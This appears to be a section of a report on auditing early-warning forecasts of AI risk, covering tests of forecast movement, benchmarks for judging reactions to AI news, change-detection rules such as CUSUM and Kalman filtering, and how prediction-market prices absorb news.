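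The test therefore needs many questions. The auditor divides average movement by the average fall in uncertainty, and a ratio above 1 indicates excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that total movement across all the questions should be at least 3. That takes about 12 questions that open at 50%, 34 that open at 10%, or more than 150 that open at 2%. Forecasts of rare harms therefore need a large set of questions, and a larger one still if many of the questions respond to the same news.

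Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.20, or 20% too much movement, for 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. An algorithm that predicts baseball games had a ratio of 0.93, so it moved slightly too little. Sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.05, which fell to 1.01 when the researchers removed very small trades. Random errors in a recorded forecast always push the ratio up, so an auditor should account for them before blaming the forecaster's judgement.

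A ratio near 1 can also hide two opposite faults. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave people a single clue about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People changed their estimates too little when the clue justified a probability above about 64%, and too much when it was weaker. They treated very weak clues as twice as strong as they were. Probabilities implied by stock-index options similarly moved too much months before the options expired and often too little in the last two weeks. An early-warning forecast with both faults would fluctuate too much on quiet days and react too little to a real shock, and the two errors could cancel out in its overall ratio.

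Running the test separately on shock days gives the wrong answer. When a forecast rises from 10% to 30% for good reasons, its movement is 0.04 while its uncertainty rises by 0.12. The jump looks excessive because the selection leaves out the quiet days when the forecast fell slightly. An auditor can safely split the data only by something known in advance, such as the time left until the question resolves, which Augenblick and colleagues used.

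### Smooth paths, jumpy paths and accuracy scores

Forecasts that change smoothly look careful, but some are just reacting too slowly. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982 and found that the forecasters processed shocks slowly, a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. In the running example, moving to 18%, 22% and then 24.7% looks smoother than jumping immediately to 30%, but each of those three forecasts is further from the right answer.

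A correct forecast can also keep moving up and down for as long as the question is open. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, two politicians take turns campaigning, and the first to make a gaffe loses the election. If each turn carries a one-in-four chance of a gaffe, the correct forecast of either politician's chance of winning alternates between 43% and 57% each turn until one of them makes a gaffe.

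The drift test can wrongly report a slow reaction on questions with a deadline. If the question is whether a serious incident will happen by the end of the year, each quiet day should lower the forecast a little, because less time remains. A small chance of a sudden jump to 100% balances these declines. But if no incident happened in any of the sampled questions, the sample contains only the declines. Samples of questions about rare AI harms will often have this problem, so they must include some questions where the event did happen.

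A yearly average Brier score can hide a missed shock, as the unmoved forecaster's good score showed, but even a score for the days just after the news can fail to reveal a slow reaction. A forecast that is *g* away from the right probability adds *g*² to its expected Brier score. The 12-point gap adds 0.0144 on the first day, when even the ideal forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21. Over the whole catch-up period, the delay adds only 0.026 to the sum of the daily scores. If only the last forecast before the outcome counts, the delay may not affect the score at all. The live basketball prices that Angelini and De Angelis studied had the same Brier score as the benchmark, 0.164, although they initially moved by only about 64% of the justified amount.

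Overreaction can also go unnoticed. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence. When this person says 75%, the event happens 75% of the time, so the forecasts pass the usual calibration check. But they swing back and forth indefinitely without becoming more certain.

### Finding a benchmark for AI news

Tests of revisions and movement cannot replace benchmarks, because a forecaster can pass both while ignoring the news. Suppose a forecaster says 10% every day until the outcome and is right on average. There are no revisions to correlate, and the expected movement, all of it on the last day, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, as the test requires. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) explains why: a sequence of forecasts can be calibrated while using only part of the available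 information, provided that it keeps using whatever it used before. Detecting that a forecast ignores the news, the worst fault an early-warning forecast can have, therefore requires an outside estimate of how much the news should have changed it.

For a basketball game, a statistical model can estimate how much a forecast should move by using how often teams in the same position went on to win. AI incidents have no comparable record. An official figure can be a poor substitute because it may be slower than the forecast under audit. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared prices on the prediction market Kalshi with an official forecast that updates every hour. In Chicago, when the official forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by only about 0.02°F around the update. An auditor who used the official forecast as the benchmark would report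 a coefficient of 0.02, even though the update was not news to the traders. Similarly, someone who had already estimated Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon from other tests had little reason to change their forecast when METR's figure came out. If the benchmark tends to move towards the forecast, the benchmark is probably the slower of the two.

The auditor can wait two weeks and compare the forecast with the consensus that other forecasters have reached. This takes little work and can be done for any question, but the consensus may also be slow. If it has reached only 22% when the news justified 30%, the forecaster who moved from 10% to 18% appears to have a coefficient of 0.67 instead of 0.4. Later news can cause the opposite error: if more bad news has since moved the consensus to 40%, the coefficient appears to be 0.27. Forecasters may also copy one another, in which case their agreement is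 weak evidence of what the news justified. The auditor must at least exclude the forecast being audited from the consensus.

With many shocks, the auditor can reduce the problem of later news by using the forecast's first move to predict the total move of the consensus. Unforeseeable news then adds scatter but no bias, and a slope of 2.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.4. This method does not correct for a consensus that is itself too slow. Economists use a regression based on a similar idea to measure information rigidity in expert panels.

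Forecasters can record in advance what probability they would give if a particular event happened, which creates a benchmark that hindsight cannot affect. For example, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series, pairs the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 with four nearer-term indicators. Arithmetic can also expose careless answers to such questions. If someone's current forecast is 10%, and they give a 20% chance to an event that would raise it to 30%, then it must fall to 5% if the event does not happen, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.

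This method checks forecasters against their own earlier views, which may have been wrong. It may also set the benchmark too low. In experiments by Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024), people treated hypothetical evidence as less informative than real evidence. If a forecaster writes down 25% when the event would justify 30%, a later move to 18% gives an inflated coefficient of 0.53. Real news also seldom matches the wording of the condition. A forecaster might have planned for a METR finding that research speed had doubled, but not for one with most of the key evidence redacted.

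*Quickly resolving proxy questions.* Forecasters can also answer related questions that resolve within weeks, such as what the next model will score on a given test. This is the only one of the three substitutes that compares forecasts with what happened, and with enough questions, the outcomes provide the benchmark. If events that forecasters moved from 10% to 18% happen 30% of the time, the average coefficient was 0.4.

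A forecaster can promptly raise an expected test score but leave a risk forecast unchanged, so measuring the reaction to the proxy is not enough to tell whether the risk forecast reacts too slowly or too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later. The two kinds of forecast are therefore related, but this difference between people does not show how far one person's risk forecast should move after a surprising score, or that someone who forecasts scores well will also forecast risk well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question.

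Because the substitutes fail in different ways, an audit should use more than one and report the range. In the running example, the faulty benchmarks give coefficients from 0.27 to 0.67. All are below 1, so the auditor can conclude that the forecast reacted too slowly, though not exactly how slowly. If some had been above 1, the auditor couldn't tell whether the forecast reacted too slowly or too much, and would need more shocks before asking the forecaster to react differently.

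## How faster reaction brings more false alarms

A forecaster whose forecast reacts too slowly could change it more after each piece of news, but the forecast would then also react more to noise. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe the same conflict for alarms, because wanting to detect a change quickly makes people "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays. Simple alarm rules show how many more false alarms come with a given gain in speed.

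### One number sets both the lag and the noise

Exponential smoothing is about the simplest way to revise an estimate. After each observation *y*, the estimate moves a fixed fraction *g*, called the gain, of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + *g* × (*y* − old estimate).

AI ability is already rising, so *y* is best defined as a new model's distance above or below the expected trend. *y* then varies around zero until the trend changes.

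If the true level jumps and stays at its new value, each observation closes a share *g* of the gap, just as the slow forecaster closed a third of it each day. After *n* observations, (1 − *g*)^*n* of the original gap remains.

The noise takes one more step. The estimate is a weighted sum of past observations, with weight *g* on the latest, *g*(1 − *g*) on the one before, *g*(1 − *g*)² on the one before that, and so on. If the errors are independent and each has variance *σ*², the variance of the estimate settles at

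*σ*² *g*² × [1 + (1 − *g*)² + (1 − *g*)⁴ + …] = *σ*² × *g* / (2 − *g*).

The square root of *g*/(2 − *g*) gives the typical error of the estimate as a share of the typical error of one observation.

| Gain | Typical error, relative to one observation | Observations needed to absorb 90% of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 4 |

If one frontier model appears each month, a forecast with the lower gain takes 11 months to absorb 90% of a jump, and one with the higher gain takes four. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about eightfold in 11 months and about twofold in four.

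Suppose an alarm sounds when the estimate is above the trend by the typical error of one observation, and errors are normally distributed. With a gain of 0.2, that threshold is three times the estimate's typical error, and noise alone triggers the alarm in about one month in 740. With a gain of 0.5, the threshold is only 1.7 times the estimate's typical error, and noise triggers the alarm in about one month in 24. Raising the gain from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore cuts the lag from 11 months to four but makes a false alarm about thirty times as likely in any given month.

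The forecaster can respond by raising the threshold, but the alarm then loses some of its speed. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) set the threshold for each of ten gains so that false alarms came 500 observations apart on average, then calculated how long the alarm took to detect jumps of different sizes. The table shows the results for four of the gains, with jumps measured in standard deviations of a single observation.

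| Gain | Observations to detect a jump of 1 | A jump of 2 | A jump of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 (latest observation only) | 54.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 |

To keep the same false-alarm rate as a slower estimate, a faster one needs a much higher threshold, so it takes longer to detect small jumps and is quicker only for large ones. A public forecast and an alarm may therefore need different gains, even if they use the same data.

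### Choosing the gain

The right gain depends on how much of a typical surprise is real. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates this share from two kinds of uncertainty. Let *P* be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the true level just before a new observation, and *V* the variance of the measurement error. The gain is

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *V*).

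A forecaster who is very unsure of the true level, or who has a very accurate measurement, should move almost all the way to the measurement. After the observation, the uncertainty falls to (1 − *K*)*P*. Before the next one, it rises by *Q*, the variance of the true level's ordinary monthly change. If *Q* and *V* stay the same, the gain settles where *K*²/(1 − *K*) = *Q*/*V*. A gain of 0.2 is right when the true level's typical monthly change is about 22% of the typical measurement error, and 0.5 is right when it is about 71%.

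A forecaster can react fully to a new figure by moving only part of the way to it. If the right gain is 0.5 and a model scores 10 points above expectation, the forecast should rise by 5 points. A forecaster who moves 5 points has an updating coefficient of 1, while one who uses a gain of 0.2 moves 2 points and has a coefficient of 0.4.

The standard filter's weakness is that its gain depends only on *Q* and *V*, not on how surprising the latest observation was. Someone who estimates *Q* from two calm years may get a gain of 0.2. If the true level then jumps by three times the measurement error, the filter's estimate still moves only a fifth of the way toward each new observation and needs 11 observations to absorb 90% of the jump.

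The forecaster can avoid this by increasing *P* when news suggests that the true level may have shifted. With *V* set to 1, *P* is 0.25 in the calm period. If a disclosure suggests a shift of around three measurement errors, the forecaster adds 3² = 9 to *P* for that month. The gain rises to 9.25/10.25, or about 0.90, so the forecast covers about 90% of the jump after one observation. The gain is 0.49 and 0.35 at the next two observations, then falls back towards 0.2. If the level had not shifted, the forecast takes in most of one measurement's error, which later observations gradually remove.

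Choosing the gain that worked best on past data does not solve the problem. In 1986, J. Stuart Hunter proposed picking the gain that gave the smallest errors when forecasting the next observation. Lucas and Saccucci considered past data a useful guide, but argued that the gain should also protect against shifts that have not happened yet. Their objection is especially strong for AI, because a gain chosen from a calm record will always be low.

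### An alarm that adds up small surprises

Raising the gain after a shock requires some way to tell that one has occurred. A rule that looks only at the latest observation will miss a modest change, because no single figure is extreme enough. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better rule in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive observations. It works as follows:

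1. Express each observation as *z*, its distance above the expected level in standard deviations.
2. Subtract an allowance *k* and add the result to a running sum *S*.
3. If the sum is negative, set it to zero.
4. Sound the alarm if the sum reaches a threshold *h*.

The new sum is max(0, *S* + *z* − *k*). According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance, *k*, is half the shift that the user wants to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5, so the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per observation before the shift and rise by 0.5 per observation after it. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative means that a real change doesn't first have to cancel a large negative sum built up over a long calm period.

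In this invented example, the true level rises by one standard deviation from the fifth observation onwards.

| Observation | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

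The alarm sounds at the tenth observation with a threshold of 4 and at the eighth with a threshold of 3. No single value reaches 2, so a rule that waits for one observation three standard deviations above the trend would not have raised an alarm. The table also gives an estimate of when the change began, usually taken as the observation just after the sum was last at zero. Here that is the fifth, which is correct.

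The number of observations before an alarm is called the run length. Its average when nothing has changed measures how rare false alarms are, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by that average. The software company SAS publishes the averages for many designs. These are for an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm that looks only for increases:

| Threshold | Observations between false alarms | To detect a shift of 1 | To detect a shift of 2 |
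|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With one model a month, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 extends the average time between false alarms from about 10 years to 28, but adds two months to the detection of a small shift. That delay matters because an alarm set at half the dangerous time horizon leaves only about 3.6 months for the whole chain from event to action. Even a threshold of 2, with a false alarm about every three years, would take longer than that to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It would detect a shift of two standard deviations in time, leaving about seven weeks for the rest of the chain.

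A false alarm can come early even when the average time between false alarms is long. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that with a high threshold, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so one is about equally likely in any month. An alarm that averages 118 months between false alarms has about a 10% chance of giving one in its first year.

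### What the optimality proofs promise

In 1971, Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, studied whether a cleverer alarm rule could avoid this tradeoff. He considered all rules whose false alarms are at least some chosen number of observations apart on average, and he judged each by its average delay if the change comes at the worst possible date, after the least helpful possible data. He needed a worst case because, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, no rule has the shortest delay for every possible date of change. For example, a rule that is unusually sensitive every June will do well if the change comes in June.

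Lorden proved that as false alarms become rarer, the worst-case delay of CUSUM gets proportionally closer to the smallest that any rule can achieve. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves that minimum exactly, however rare the false alarms have to be. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) credits Ya'acov Ritov with a further proof in 1990. For example, if someone will accept a false alarm only every 335 observations, no other rule using the same data can guarantee a shorter delay than CUSUM.

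The proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the user knows their distribution before and after the change. An alarm tuned to a shift of one standard deviation will take much longer to detect a smaller one. In SAS's figures, at a threshold of 4, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 27 observations, compared with 8.4 for a shift of one standard deviation.

Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the best possible delay when false alarms are rare:

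delay in observations ≈ ln *A* / *I*.

Here *A* is the average number of observations between false alarms, and *I* is the average evidence for the change from one observation. For a shift of *δ* standard deviations, *I* is *δ*²/2. The formula is rough when the interval between false alarms is short. With *A* at 335 and *δ* at 1, it gives a delay of 11.6 observations, while SAS's figure is 8.4. But it predicts well how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. For the same shift, making them three times as rare should add 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2 observations, and in SAS's table each step that makes them nearly three times as rare adds two.

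### A probability of change instead of a yes or no

CUSUM says nothing about how likely a change is until the moment it sounds. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe an algorithm that keeps a probability for every possible date of the most recent change. When an observation arrives, the algorithm does four things:

1. For each possible date, it calculates how likely the new observation was, judging by the data since that date.
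2. It multiplies the date's probability by this likelihood.
3. It transfers a share 1/*λ* of each result to the possibility that a change has just occurred, where *λ* is the average number of observations expected between changes.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The forecast is an average of the predictions for all these dates, weighted by their probabilities. When a recent change becomes likely, older data lose their influence, so the forecast moves further towards new observations and becomes less certain. Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on well-drilling measurements, whose average changes abruptly between layers of rock. The forecast's error bars widened immediately after each change. The algorithm thus uses the data to produce the temporary rise in gain that a Kalman filter user has to add by hand.

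A simpler rule, from the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, can be run on the ten observations above. It assumes that there will be one change and that its size is known. If *p* is the probability so far that the change has happened, the rule first raises it to *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*λ*, to allow for a change since the last observation. It then applies Bayes' rule:

new *p* = *qL* / (*qL* + 1 − *q*).

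*L* is how many times as likely the observation is after the change as before it. For a shift of one standard deviation, *L* = e^(*z* − 0.5), and CUSUM adds its logarithm, *z* − 0.5, to the running sum.

If changes come every 50 observations on average, the probability of a change is 3% after the fourth observation, 11% after the fifth, 34% after the seventh, 62% after the eighth and 89% after the tenth. A reader who sees 34% can start checking other evidence three months before the CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 4 would sound.

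But the answer depends heavily on *λ*. If changes come every 10 observations instead, the probability is already 14% after the fourth observation, when nothing has happened, and 78% after the seventh. Adams and MacKay set *λ* at 250 observations for the well and for daily share returns, and at 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters. Those series were long, but the history of AI contains too few changes to estimate *λ* well, so the forecaster has to choose it largely by judgement and should publish the result for several values.

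If *λ* is right, Shiryaev's rule of sounding the alarm at a fixed probability provably gives the shortest average delay for a given chance that the alarm is false. Someone still has to choose that probability by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed one. Adams and MacKay's paper illustrates the algorithm on three series but does not measure how often it would raise false alarms.

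### Why a change in rate takes longer to detect

Because a faster rate opens a gap from the old trend only gradually, the early observations contain very little evidence of it.

A series can jump one standard deviation from its old trend, or its rate can increase so that it moves a further twelfth of a standard deviation away each month and reaches the same gap after a year. An observation *x* standard deviations from the old trend gives evidence of *x*²/2 on average, so the jump gives 144 times as much evidence as the change in rate in the first month. After *n* months, the total is *n*/2 for the jump and roughly *n*³/864 for the change in rate. An alarm with 335 observations between false alarms needs a total of about ln 335 = 5.8, which takes roughly 12 months to reach for the jump and 17 for the change in rate.

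Halving the measurement error would also help less with the change in rate, where the delay would fall from 17 months to 11, than with the jump, where it would fall from 12 months to three. Larger changes in rate are easier to detect, and Ho and colleagues' simulated detector took only two to three months to detect a doubling of the rate.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the old trend is known exactly. In practice, the forecaster has to extend an estimated trend line, and any error in its slope looks just like a small change in rate.

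Exponential smoothing also never catches up with a steady trend. If the data rise by *b* per observation and the gain is *g*, the forecast of the next value settles at *b*/*g* too low. In a worked example, *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, from the US standards institute NIST, applies a gain of 0.3 to ten figures that rise from 6.4 to 22.4. The forecast for the last figure is 15.4. A forecaster who smooths deviations from an old trend will have the same problem once the rate changes. They can estimate the slope with a second smoothing rule, but the gain of that rule involves the same tradeoff between lag and noise.

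### What sparse and irregular releases do to the guarantees

Run lengths are measured in observations, not days. In Xie and colleagues' example, a delay of 60 observations lasts two months if data arrive daily, but one second if they arrive 60 times a second. If one frontier model were measured every two months instead of every month, CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would take 17 months on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Irregular releases also make the delay harder to predict, because if a change comes just after a cluster of releases, the next data point may be months away.

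The false-alarm figures are even less reliable. They assume that errors are independent, but models from the same company are often similar, and METR tests different models on many of the same tasks, so an error in one model's result is likely to recur in the next. Bourazas gives an example of a CUSUM alarm designed to go 200 observations between false alarms. When each observation had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the actual gap was 38. The standard remedy is to model the correlation and apply CUSUM to the residuals, but estimating the correlation requires a long record without sudden changes.

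Another problem is that the forecaster has to estimate the expected level from a short record. With 16 earlier models, the typical error in that estimate is a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that amount, SAS's figures imply that a CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 4 will sound falsely every 77 observations instead of every 335. If it is too high by the same amount, detecting a shift of one standard deviation will take 13 observations instead of 8.4. Underestimating the measurement error is even worse. In Bourazas' example, errors twice as large as expected cut the interval between false alarms from 200 observations to about 15.

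The published run lengths are therefore useful for comparing thresholds, but not as the false-alarm rate of a real AI alarm. A builder can get a better estimate by running the alarm on simulated data with the same gaps between releases, size of error and correlation as the real record.

*Sequential change detection revisited* suggests that knowing when a change can occur might allow faster detection than CUSUM. The ability of public models can jump only when a company releases a new model, so a forecaster could assume a higher chance of change on major release dates and a lower one in between.

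### The two ways to reduce lag and noise together

A forecaster with a badly chosen gain or threshold can improve both by choosing a better one. Once the rule is well tuned, only better data can help. Suppose *m* observations arrive each month, the true level jumps by *J*, and each observation has a typical error of *σ*. The formula for the best possible delay becomes

delay in months ≈ 2*σ*² ln *A* / (*m* *J*²).

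The forecaster doesn't control *J*, and reducing *A* causes more false alarms. The remaining options are to increase *m* by using more frequent data or to reduce *σ* by using less noisy data.

The same is true of exponential smoothing. With monthly data, a gain of 0.5 absorbs 90% of a jump in four months and has a typical error of 0.58. With weekly data of the same quality, a gain of 0.2 takes 11 weeks and has a typical error of 0.33, so it is both faster and more accurate. If the forecaster instead kept the monthly data and halved the measurement error, a gain of 0.5 would still take four months, but its typical error would be 0.29, lower than the 0.33 that a gain of 0.2 gives with the original data.

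More data help only if they contain new information. Ten news articles about one METR figure count as one observation, and a forecast that moves after each article will overreact. Repeating a test on the same model also has limited value. Lucas and Saccucci point out that taking several samples at once reduces only the short-term part of the variation. Suppose the typical error is 1, made up of test noise of 0.8 and real differences between models of 0.6 (the variances add up, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1). Four times as many test runs would halve the test noise and reduce the typical error to 0.72, but no number of runs could bring it below 0.6 without measurements of more models.

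## Prediction markets and financial markets

A market price can change at any moment, so it could supply the frequent new data that reduce both lag and noise. Whether a price change contains new information depends on who traded and how much money was available to take the other side of the trade.

### How news gets into a price

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a Yes contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the difference between them is the spread. The midpoint between the bid and the ask serves as the market's probability.

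In an invented case, a contract on a serious AI incident this month has a bid of 18¢ and an ask of 22¢, so the market's probability is 20%. News arrives that justifies 40%. Before anyone reacts, these contracts are for sale:

| Price | Contracts on offer | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 22¢ | 500 | $110 |
| 26¢ | 500 | $130 |
| 32¢ | 1,000 | $320 |
| 38¢ | 2,000 | $760 |

The first trader to understand the news has $240 to spend and buys the two cheapest lots. The ask is now 32¢. If the bid is still 18¢, the midpoint is 25%, so it has moved by a quarter of the justified change (an updating coefficient of 0.25). The rest of the change will come only when other buyers notice the news or the sellers withdraw their old offers.

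Buying all 4,000 contracts would cost $1,320, and at a 40% chance they are worth $1,600 on average. The expected profit is $280, a small reward for reading a long technical report and risking $1,320. If the market were a hundred times as deep, the expected profit would be $28,000. Thin markets therefore attract few people who could correct them. The spread also causes a smaller error, because a trader who puts the chance between 18% and 22% has no reason to trade.

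Even on large markets, few traders do this correcting. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), a working paper by Gomez-Cram and three colleagues, analysed 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Gomez-Cram summarises it in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* About 3% of accounts made persistent profits. These accounts reacted to news as soon as it arrived and generated most of the movement of prices towards the right value (price discovery). The other accounts did most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, and the skilled minority profited from their losses. For someone watching an AI contract, the number of traders therefore matters less than whether any of them are skilled, and a market with little money in it gives skilled traders little reason to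 join.

### What basketball and football show about speed

Angelini and De Angelis measured how complete the first reaction is. They matched minute-by-minute prices of Kalshi's contracts on 1,438 US professional basketball games between April 2025 and May 2026 to a timed log of every score, foul and turnover. Their benchmark was a statistical model that estimates the probability of winning from the pre-game price, the score and the time left. The model did not use live prices, and it estimated each game's probabilities from other games.

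The price moved about 64% as much as the benchmark within the same minute. This share stayed between 64% and 70% across five versions of the benchmark, and leaving out stale prices and wide spreads hardly changed it. It fell to about 51% in the final stages of close games.

The price then drifted in the expected direction, moving another 2.0 points over the next five minutes and 2.4 over fifteen for every 10 points of gap. After a 10-point shock, the price would therefore typically have moved 6.4 points at once, 7.1 after five minutes and 7.2 after fifteen. Subtracting the benchmark's own later changes, which can exaggerate drift, raised the drift to 4.6 and 4.8 points per 10 points of gap.

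If slow trading were the only cause of the gap, more of it would probably close within fifteen minutes. Error in the benchmark may explain some of the gap, in which case the true coefficient is higher than 0.64. The one-minute data may also contribute, since traders have no time to respond to a basket scored in the last seconds of a minute before the next price is recorded. Nearly two-thirds of the fifteen-minute drift came in the first minute.

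Prices reacted less completely when spreads were wide and trading was light. In busy markets, prices adjusted faster to conspicuous events, such as three-point shots and lead changes, than to other news. In thin markets that advantage shrank and eventually reversed, and prices did not catch up any faster afterwards. Trading on the drift that followed an incomplete reaction gained about 0.4¢ per contract at the midpoint but lost 1.2¢ after paying the spread, so traders had little reason to remove it.

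Studies of other sudden news found faster reactions. According to Angelini and De Angelis, Croxson and Reade (2014), in *Information and Efficiency*, found that betting prices adjusted quickly and fully to football goals scored just before half-time. Half-time makes a good test because play stops while betting continues, so any drift during the break would be a late reaction to the goal. Gauriot and Page (2026), in *How Market Prices React to Information*, studied markets for contracts that pay a fixed sum or nothing. They found that prices mostly adjusted quickly to sudden public news but briefly underreacted to large shocks.

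The news itself probably explains part of the difference. A football match has few goals, everyone sees them, and traders know roughly how much one should move the price. Basketball scores change often and by small amounts, and the next change often comes before the price has adjusted to the last. The methods also differ. A half-time test can detect a late correction but would miss an error that nobody corrected during the break. The basketball test can detect both, but it depends on a model of what the price should have been.

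A METR figure that directly settles a contract is easy to price, much like a goal in a football betting market. Most AI news is harder to price, because traders can agree that a model has beaten the trend and still disagree about how that changes the chance of a serious incident.

### Price spikes that reverse

Markets can also move too much. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and daily price changes were either weakly correlated or tended to reverse. Opportunities for arbitrage (a riskless profit from buying on one exchange and selling on another) peaked in the last two weeks, when one would expect prices to be best informed.

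According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets showed a negative correlation between one day's change and the next. Clinton told the outlet that much of the volatility came from traders responding to events inside the market rather than to political news.

The 58% is weaker evidence than it sounds if it counts every market with a correlation below zero, because the measured correlation is negative about half the time even in a series with no pattern. Closing prices that alternate between the bid and the ask also produce reversals without anyone overreacting.

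*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the main contract. After Kalshi listed its presidential market in October 2024, its price for a Trump victory closely tracked Polymarket's, which was 2.4 points higher on average. The two findings are compatible because two prices can stay within a few points of each other for weeks even if their small daily changes are unrelated. This would have little effect on an alarm based on the price level, but an alarm that responded to every daily change would respond mostly to noise.

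Clinton and Huang also report that 93% of PredictIt's markets forecast the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. A Kalshi spokesman objected that accuracy should be measured by calibration. The exchanges also listed different questions, so the percentages aren't a fair ranking. Neither calibration nor the share of markets that beat chance measures how prices respond to news.

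Price changes after a shock do not always last. *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) compared three events from the same campaign. The price change after the presidential debate partly reversed, while the change after the assassination attempt on Trump was more lasting. When Biden dropped out, people traded heavily in both directions but the price changed little, which is consistent with traders disagreeing about what the news meant. Heavy trading alone is therefore a poor sign that the probability has changed.

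*Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that prices overreacted in the short term in Polymarket's contracts on whether companies would beat analysts' profit forecasts, but the overreaction faded over longer periods. The contracts were thinly traded, averaging about $23,000 each, and the typical price changed in only 41% of hours. Even so, prices on the day before the announcement predicted the right outcome 77% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts, and they reflected new information before the analysts revised their forecasts.

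Some markets underreact to news at first and others overreact, so a forecaster can't correct an AI price by dividing its first move by 0.64. The direction of a move is usually better evidence than its size.

### Why AI questions are harder to price

Many AI contracts are far more thinly traded than any of these markets. Orrery's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by June 30?* shows a contract at 23¢ after a fall of half a point in 24 hours. Traders had exchanged $6.33 in that time, and the spread was 5¢. The fall was a tenth of the spread, which is far too small to mean anything, even though it would look like news on a chart.

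Larger contracts can have the same problem in their less popular outcomes. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted about $319,000 in early November 2026, divided among seven ranges of value. It showed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion at its IPO. Yes cost 11.1¢ to buy and No cost 96.8¢, which is equivalent to selling Yes at 3.2¢, so the 7% was the midpoint of a range from 3% to 11%.

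Distant deadlines also distort prices, because money in a contract usually earns nothing until the contract pays out. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay almost 60¢ for a $1 contract that settles in ten days. If the contract settles in three years, the trader will pay only 0.60/1.04³ dollars, or about 53¢.

Prices far from the deadline also tend to be too close to 50%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting

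log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price.

If *a* is near zero, a value of *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 1.32 when contracts were more than a month from closing and 0.99 in their last hour. For political contracts between a week and a month from closing, *b* was 1.83. With *a* set to zero, a political price of 70% in that period corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and a price of 10% corresponds to about 2%.

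The low end matters most for rare harms, because someone who takes 10% at face value may be overstating the danger fivefold. But Le's main categories do not include AI, and *b* varies too much between politics, sport and weather for any of those values to be safely applied to AI. A builder would need many settled AI contracts to estimate the correction.

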